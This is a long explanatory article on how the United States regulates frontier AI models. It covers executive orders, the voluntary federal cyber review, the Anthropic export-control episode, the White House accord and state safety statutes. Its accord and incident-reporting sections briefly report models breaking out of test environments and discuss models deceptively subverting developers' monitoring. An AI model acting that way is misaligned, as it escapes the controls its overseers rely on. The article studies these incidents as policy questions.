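# Federal and state regulation of frontier AI models in the United States, and who should inspect them

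## What it means to review a frontier model, and who can require it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. No single law governs these models in the United States. As of December 2026, federal agencies run a voluntary review under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, and several states have binding safety statutes. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would replace those statutes or set a federal minimum while leaving them in place. The statutes and bills address catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or injury, or at least about $1 billion in damage, caused by defined kinds of model behavior or misuse. The federal review focuses more narrowly on the use of AI to break into computer systems.

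When officials and companies talk about "reviewing" or "vetting" models, they can mean a document on a company's website or a government order that takes a product offline. Comparing the laws requires first distinguishing these kinds of review.

### Compute and money as proxies for danger

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so lawmakers who want a rule that applies during development usually count the arithmetic operations used in training. Most statutes and bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is typical. It defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations and designed to produce general output and adapt to many different tasks, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).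 The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adapt a model after its original training. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

Compute is attractive as a legal test because developers know how much they will use before a training run begins, and general-purpose models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a small model that designs proteins may worry a biosecurity official more than a large one that writes essays. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), used the 10^26-operation threshold two years before California did, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The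 order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

Revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, but it roughly indicates how many people a developer reaches and whether it can afford a compliance department. Laws therefore tend to use compute to decide which models they cover and revenue to decide which developers carry the heavier duties. In California, a "large frontier developer" is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would also set its requirements in tiers by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The awkward case is a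 well-funded laboratory that has trained a very capable model but sold nothing, because it would meet the compute threshold and still avoid the heavier duties.

*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges this kind of gap in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The alternative is to test for the dangerous ability itself, as Trump's Executive Order 14409 does for cyber capabilities. This addresses the concern more directly, but it works only once a model exists, and only for dangers the testers have thought of.

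### The kinds of review, from weakest to strongest

Publishing a safety framework is the lightest duty. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. In it, the developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. No official has to approve the framework. Publication matters mainly because outsiders can then hold the company to what it wrote.

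Incident reporting also gives the state information that a company might prefer to keep private, but only after something has gone wrong. Under the same law, developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis (2025). One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs.

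In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer follows its own framework. Suppose the framework commits the company to testing, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. The auditor asks for the test records of the last few releases and looks for gaps. Evaluation means running the model to find out what it can do or tends to do. An auditor may never do this, so a company can pass an audit without any outsider having evaluated its models.

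Independent verification goes further than an audit because the outside body judges whether the safeguards are adequate. According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act would require "very large frontier developers" to have licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations, assess whether their frameworks adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. A company that promises only half a day of testing and carries it out would pass an audit, but a competent verifier should find its framework inadequate.

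A review's label does not always show which of the two kinds it is. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That phrase could describe a compliance audit, independent verification or regular evaluation, depending largely on the contracts.

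Pre-release access gives the government a model before the public gets it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that on May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. When an agency's own staff do the testing, this is a form of government inspection. Access alone doesn't give the government power to delay a release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) similarly interprets Executive Order 14409 as an attempt to gain visibility without a formal approval process.

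Under licensing, a company may not release a model, or in some versions train it, until an official gives permission. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described such a system in May when he talked of releasing models only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order Trump signed four weeks later did not adopt licensing.

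An order to stop is the strongest measure, and the government has used it. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, received a directive to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive. The concern was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called it narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. This account comes from a party to the dispute, and the government did not publish its own. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government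 standoff* (2026) reports that access was back by July 1.

The episode was in effect a recall, though in form it seems to have been a licensing rule. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in the letter that ended it, reserved the right to reimpose "a license requirement". The US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so granting pre-release access gives a developer no assurance against a later order.

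The ranking is rough, because pre-release access gives an agency more direct contact with the model than verification does but may leave it with less power to change anything.

### Five questions to ask of any regime

Because the names mislead, it is safer to compare regimes by asking the same things of each:

1. Who is covered?
2. What must the developer show?
3. At what moment?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows from a bad result?

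Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model weights, and the physical and cyber protections around both. In practice, the term meant models above the compute thresholds until the Secretary of Commerce set better ones. The companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. Until federal guidance on such tests existed, they had to include results from any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

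The duty to report began early, since it applied "on an ongoing basis" and covered planned training runs. Companies tested their own models and sent the results to the Commerce Department. Section 4.2 attached no consequence to a bad result, so a company whose model did badly on every test had to report that, along with any measures it had taken, and could then release the model.

The reports were nonetheless mandatory, since the section instructed the Secretary of Commerce to "require" them. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the Biden administration's safety push as voluntary too, which fits the guidelines elsewhere in Biden's order but not this section.

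### Who can make the rules

Biden's reporting duty rested on an older statute, the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. He needed a statute because an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can tell an agency to test models or publish guidance, but it cannot by itself oblige a private company to do anything. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order, because the president's power has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

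Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cites no such statute for its review of models and instructs only agencies. The limit is even clearer in Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that this order imposes no obligation on private parties and that only Congress can change the statutory definition.

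The June directive to Anthropic probably followed the same rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that it was most likely based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has often used such letters for semiconductors, but applying one to a commercial AI model, and to every foreign national in the world, was new. Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. That statement limits only the authority agencies can get from that section, so they keep the powers Congress gave them in other laws.

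Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended the reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

State statutes are more durable because the next governor cannot repeal them alone, and they can bind companies directly and impose penalties. They are also harder to enact, as California showed with SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to adopt a written safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued violators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29,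 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law kept the 10^26 training compute threshold that he had criticized, but dropped the yearly audit, the shutdown requirement and most of the cost to developers. It lightened developers' duties without improving the targeting, though his veto message might have led one to expect both. As a state law, it can also be preempted, or displaced by federal law.

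An act of Congress has neither weakness. Congress can bind developers in every state, create a licensing power where none exists, pay for inspectors, and decide how much state law survives, but it has not passed such an act for frontier models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and that one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act is already rewriting it. Those majorities are enough to pass a bill through the House, but they fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Any statute before 2029 will therefore probably need Republican votes and Trump's signature.

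### How the White House came back to review

For its first year, the second Trump administration wanted no role in reviewing frontier models. Weeks after the rescission, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to Axios.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a general-purpose model whose skill at understanding and modifying complex software also makes it good at finding flaws. The company reported that the model had already identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't patched, across critical infrastructure. It gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build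 or maintain critical software, so that defenders could repair their systems first. The federal government took the claim seriously even though the count was Anthropic's own and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" two months earlier.

The government had no say when a private company chose which partners would get a head start on repairing the country's software, and another company might choose differently. By early May, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities and Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up. White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order, and some favored giving the government first access to new models but no power to block their release.

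Mythos was only part of the cause. The White House's cyber office was also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments planned to use. This work began before Mythos appeared, according to one of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Mythos probably turned a limited project about the government's own purchases into a question about every frontier model, and gave officials who already wanted a review the argument they needed. An analysis on Mondaq (2026) describes months of debate inside the administration between those worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. The June 2 order was a compromise between them. It lets developers offer the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, but doesn't require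 them to.

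## The federal executive's voluntary review before release

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 set up the federal review. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to produce a secret test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and a framework through which developers could submit their models. The Treasury secretary shares the lead with the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks.

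### Section 3, clause by clause

Clause (a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Officials also choose the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The definition does not depend on training compute or revenue, so a small model that is unusually good at breaking into networks could qualify.

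Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't work out from public documents whether its model is above it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. A practical reason for the secrecy is that a published test would show developers what to train for and hostile governments which skills worry American officials. But it also means a developer can find out only by asking, which clause (b) allows while a model is still in development.

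Once the NSA director has designated a model under the order, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Protections for the developer include confidentiality, cybersecurity and limits on how officials may use and disclose what they learn. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can help secure critical infrastructure. Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

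Under the order, the 30 days run up to the date a developer gives the model to its selected partners, not the date of public release. Breaking Defense (2026) wrongly described companies as giving both the government and selected partners access for 30 days before publication. Suppose a developer plans to give its partners a model on October 1 and release it to the public on November 15. The government's access can begin on September 1, 30 days before the partners get the model and 75 days before the public does. If the 30 days ran up to public release, the government's access would begin on October 16, 15 days after the partners got the model.

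The order sets no minimum for either stage. Two days of government access would satisfy "up to 30 days", and a developer could release its model to the public the day after its partners received it. It is less clear how the order applies to a developer that skips the partner stage, because the 30 days would then have no end date. The framework may address this, but the White House has not published it.

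### From a 90-day draft to an unpublished framework

An earlier draft would have asked developers for 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump was due to sign a version on May 21, with technology executives present, but called off the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". PBS News reported that the signed order's 30 days were fewer than some in the industry had expected. The difference is considerable for a laboratory that replaces its best model every few months, and for testers, who have a third of the time the earlier draft would have given them to find something the developer missed.

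Washington Technology noted that the signed order gives the Commerce secretary a consulting role through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already completed more than 40 model assessments by early May. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had signed in 2024, and five leading developers were now giving CAISI early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These agreements are separate from the order's framework. A developer can let CAISI evaluate a model without asking the NSA whether it is a covered frontier model, and the order does not specify how the two processes relate.

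Officials finished the framework at about the time the order required. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was complete and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also declined to disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the testing metrics were also undisclosed.

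Five weeks later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There also appears to be no public list of participants or submitted models, so outsiders can't tell how many models, if any, the review has covered. The order calls for a classified benchmark but doesn't require the framework to be classified. The reasons for keeping a test secret don't obviously apply to the framework's rules on confidentiality, timing and the choice of partners.

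### The White House Accord

The September 29 accord relies on companies to check themselves and to hire outsiders. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

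The accord describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It should also ensure that its models don't break into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

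The accord covers cases that section 3 does not. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold, but the accord clearly covers it. The accord also applies during training, when some of the recent incidents occurred. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. A review timed to a model's release may come too late to prevent such incidents.

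The accord's weakness is enforcement. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it appoints no common auditor, sets no testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards in regular meetings. An auditor who found that a company's controls had failed would report to that company's own board committee. If the committee did nothing, the accord would give the government no new power to fine the company or block its model.

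Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explains that this means the signatories face political and reputational pressure but no legal obligation. The signatories accepted that some of the measures might eventually become law. They also set themselves the year-end deadline for hiring auditors, and outsiders can at least check whether they meet it.

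### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent's membership links the task force directly to section 3, since his department shares the lead on the framework.

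The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters. Counted from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The Force is also to study how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better using its existing authorities. The instruction to study incident reporting does not itself require any developer to report.

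Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in technology (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. A task force that starts from that view seems unlikely to recommend licensing. Its interest in existing authorities may matter more, because the government has already stretched one of them a long way.

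### What happens on day 25

Suppose a developer gives the government a model for the full 30 days. On day 25, NSA testers find that the model can take control of electricity substations without human help. Officials ask the developer to hold the model back, but the developer releases it anyway.

Section 3 of the order gives the government no power to stop the release. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this doesn't cover a company that only released the model. Even warning the public could be awkward, because the government's access is subject to nondisclosure requirements whose terms are unknown.

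Officials would have to use powers outside the order. The quickest is probably an "is informed" letter, the export-license instrument that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a federal rule.

The June letter has since become public, and its legal basis looks uneven. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited both a regulation on military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

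The main legal question is whether using a model amounts to exporting it. Under Commerce's regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Claude and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

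Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release.

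Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis for export controls. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify as technology. This could justify controls on certain answers, but it is a weaker basis for cutting off every foreign user, unless the developer's filters can't reliably block those answers. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, because existing controls had not traditionally covered it.

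A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

Even a lawful letter of this kind would not be a complete ban. Anthropic had to switch its models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, but a developer that could verify citizenship and residence might cut off foreign users and keep serving Americans. The letter would then do little to stop an attacker inside the country.

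The timing matters even more if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. Weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, so a letter sent on day 25 would have a stronger legal basis than one aimed at a chat service. A letter sent a week after publication would accomplish almost nothing, because people around the world would already have copies and the regulations exempt widely disseminated software.

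In practice, the government could probably interrupt the release of a model that the developer runs on its own servers. Anthropic complied within hours while disputing the government's reasons, and most companies would likely do the same. Whether the government would win a lawsuit is much less certain.

### Pressure without an order

The possibility of such a letter gives developers more reason to comply with a request. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, says that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that later that month OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small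 group of vetted partners, although no public order required it to do so.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". His objection concerns the most commercially important part of section 3. Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview in April, but under clause (b) officials share that choice. In late June they went further, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 only to certain trusted American organizations. Early access helps partners repair their software first, and it also gives the developer its first customers. An official who is slow to approve partners can therefore cost a company money without issuing any order.

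The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the June order, says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Outsiders cannot check this without published criteria for trusted partners. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. That makes the suspicion of favoritism harder to dismiss.

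Federal contracts are another source of pressure. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA therefore judges models for a government that could also be a large customer. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Trump had already told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Other developers therefore know he is prepared to withdraw business. There is no public evidence that officials have made any contract depend on joining the framework, but a company deciding whether to join has good reason to consider that they might.

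Anthropic has the least room to refuse, so its participation is voluntary only in a limited sense. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded the company's agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. Anthropic also promised pre-release access to its models and safety measures, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement, which could return if the company breaks these commitments.

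The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. That describes the largest laboratories' position well, but it is much less true of a start-up that has no federal customers and whose model is far below the NSA's threshold. Such a start-up can ignore section 3 altogether.

These pressures may also distort the review. A developer that submits a model risks giving officials the evidence for a letter against it, so a cautious company might share less or submit later. But not submitting is also risky. The report that led to the action against Fable 5 reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, after the model was on the market. Anthropic then had to withdraw a product that customers were using, which is usually worse than delaying a release.

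### The case for keeping it voluntary

The best argument for the scheme is speed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Trump signed the order in June, and officials had a framework by early August. A statute would almost certainly have taken longer. The NSA can also revise its benchmark as models improve, without waiting for Congress to amend a definition.

Cooperation also has practical benefits. Developers understand their own models better than any agency does, and they are more likely to explain how to test them properly if they expect a useful result and no penalty. CAISI's 40 assessments show that companies will submit to at least some government inspection without a law compelling them. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP.

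This argument depends on developers continuing to participate. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The developer most likely to refuse may also be the one that most needs checking. The order funds the scheme only from existing appropriations. If the scheme succeeds, federal systems will hold sensitive details about the most capable models, which would make those systems attractive targets for the attackers the review is meant to frustrate.

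Some critics want the government to have more formal power. Anthropic said on the day of the June directive that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also accepts that the government may need to block a model in extraordinary situations, but wants rules that protect such decisions from "impulse and political favoritism". Anthropic had an obvious interest in criticizing the process that had just shut down its products, but the complaint is sound. Under the present arrangement, the government could realistically compel companies without the published standard or defined procedure that a licensing law would normally provide.

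The administration could fix part of this without Congress. It could publish the framework while keeping the benchmark secret, explain how it chooses trusted partners, and commit to a procedure for disputes before it sends another letter. These steps would not slow the review, but they would make it harder for officials to improvise.

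## What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the first duties under Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, begin the same day. Compliance with these laws is mandatory, while participation in the federal review is voluntary.

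The three laws are similar. New York rewrote its act to be closer to California's, and Illinois' law largely follows both, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that complies with one law already meets most of the requirements of the other two.

### Who the laws cover

New York and Illinois use the same thresholds as California. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the threshold for a large frontier developer is $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. California and New York also count affiliates' revenue, so in those states a frontier developer that earns $40 million a year is large if a $2 billion company owns it.

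The independent laboratory still has some duties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as do those in the RAISE Act. If the independent laboratory concealed a critical safety incident, it would break California's law but not face the fine.

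### What a large developer must show

The main document is the frontier AI framework. In California, it must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

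California and New York require frameworks that cover the same subjects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but the laws' wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended New York's act, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general might therefore have a better case against a company with a vague framework.

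A large developer's transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the new model, the results of those assessments, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put this information in a system card, the technical document that laboratories often publish with a new model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same option in Illinois.

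The duty to publish this report depends on what counts as deploying a model. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer would therefore not have to publish a report if it gave a model to the National Security Agency for testing. It probably would have to if it gave the model to 50 companies to look for flaws in their own software, even if the public never got access, because those companies would be using the model rather than evaluating it.

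A company that uses its frontier model only for its own research owes no transparency report, because it has not deployed the model. Its framework must still address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York also requires summaries, but a developer there needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. Both states keep the summaries confidential.

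### Which incidents count, and how fast

California and New York define a critical safety incident narrowly. If a model's weights are stolen, they require a report only once the theft has resulted in death or bodily injury. This threshold is odd, because a warning would be most useful before anyone has used the stolen model to do harm.

The definition may also miss this year's break-ins by models that got out of their test environments. Loss of control of a model counts under the two laws only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in could also count as harm from a catastrophic risk, but that normally means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The last way it could count is if the model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that demonstrates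 materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that only exploited a flaw in its test environment to get out might not meet that description, so its developer could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to report.

California requires developers to report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The deadlines can be more than 12 days apart because the two periods may start on different dates. If a company's engineers find convincing evidence of an incident on June 1 and its investigators confirm it on June 20, New York's deadline is June 4, but the company could argue that California's is July 5 because "discovering" an incident means confirming it.

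The main provisions compare as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
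| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
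| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Company registration | No | Yes | Yes |

For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's sales, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The total could be higher because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws do not clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation. An attorney general might count several violations in one day, but a court would have to accept the count.

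The New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini, so people harmed by a model cannot use them to sue its developer. California's law has no such express bar, but only the state's attorney general can recover its civil penalties. The California law also lets employees who work on these risks sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation.

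New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors, though the firm presents these same features of Illinois' law as an advance on California's.

### Release does not wait for approval

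None of the three laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. In California and New York, a developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, but neither law assigns an official to read the report first. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same timing in Illinois. The audits there are yearly and are not tied to model releases, so a company could release a model in February and not be audited until November.

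New York comes closest to an exception. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and pay their share of the new office's costs. Because the ban covers development, on paper it applies earlier than many licensing proposals would. A large developer that failed to file would break the law by training a frontier model in New York, even if the model were safe.

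But the statement describes the company and contains nothing about the model's safety. It lists the developer's names and addresses, its contact people and its major owners, which for a privately held company means anyone with at least 5 percent. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The requirement is a business registration, because the developer only has to file the statement and officials don't have to judge whether a model is fit for release. The office decides what the statement must contain and could ask for more, but turning an ownership form into a safety permit would risk a lawsuit. Illinois also requires large developers to keep ownership and business information on file with the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

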